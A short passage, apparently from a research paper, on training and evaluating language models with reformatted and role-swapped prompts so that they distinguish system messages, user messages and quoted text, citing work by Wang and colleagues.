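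A safer design would train on reformatted prompts that should get the same reply, and also on prompts where the same words appear in another role or inside quotation marks and should get a different one. Wang and colleagues' swapped examples provide this contrast for system and user messages, and their position gap also makes the roles easier to tell apart. Evaluations need both kinds of prompt too, because a model that ignores every format cue would score perfectly when the reply should stay the same and fail whenever it should change.
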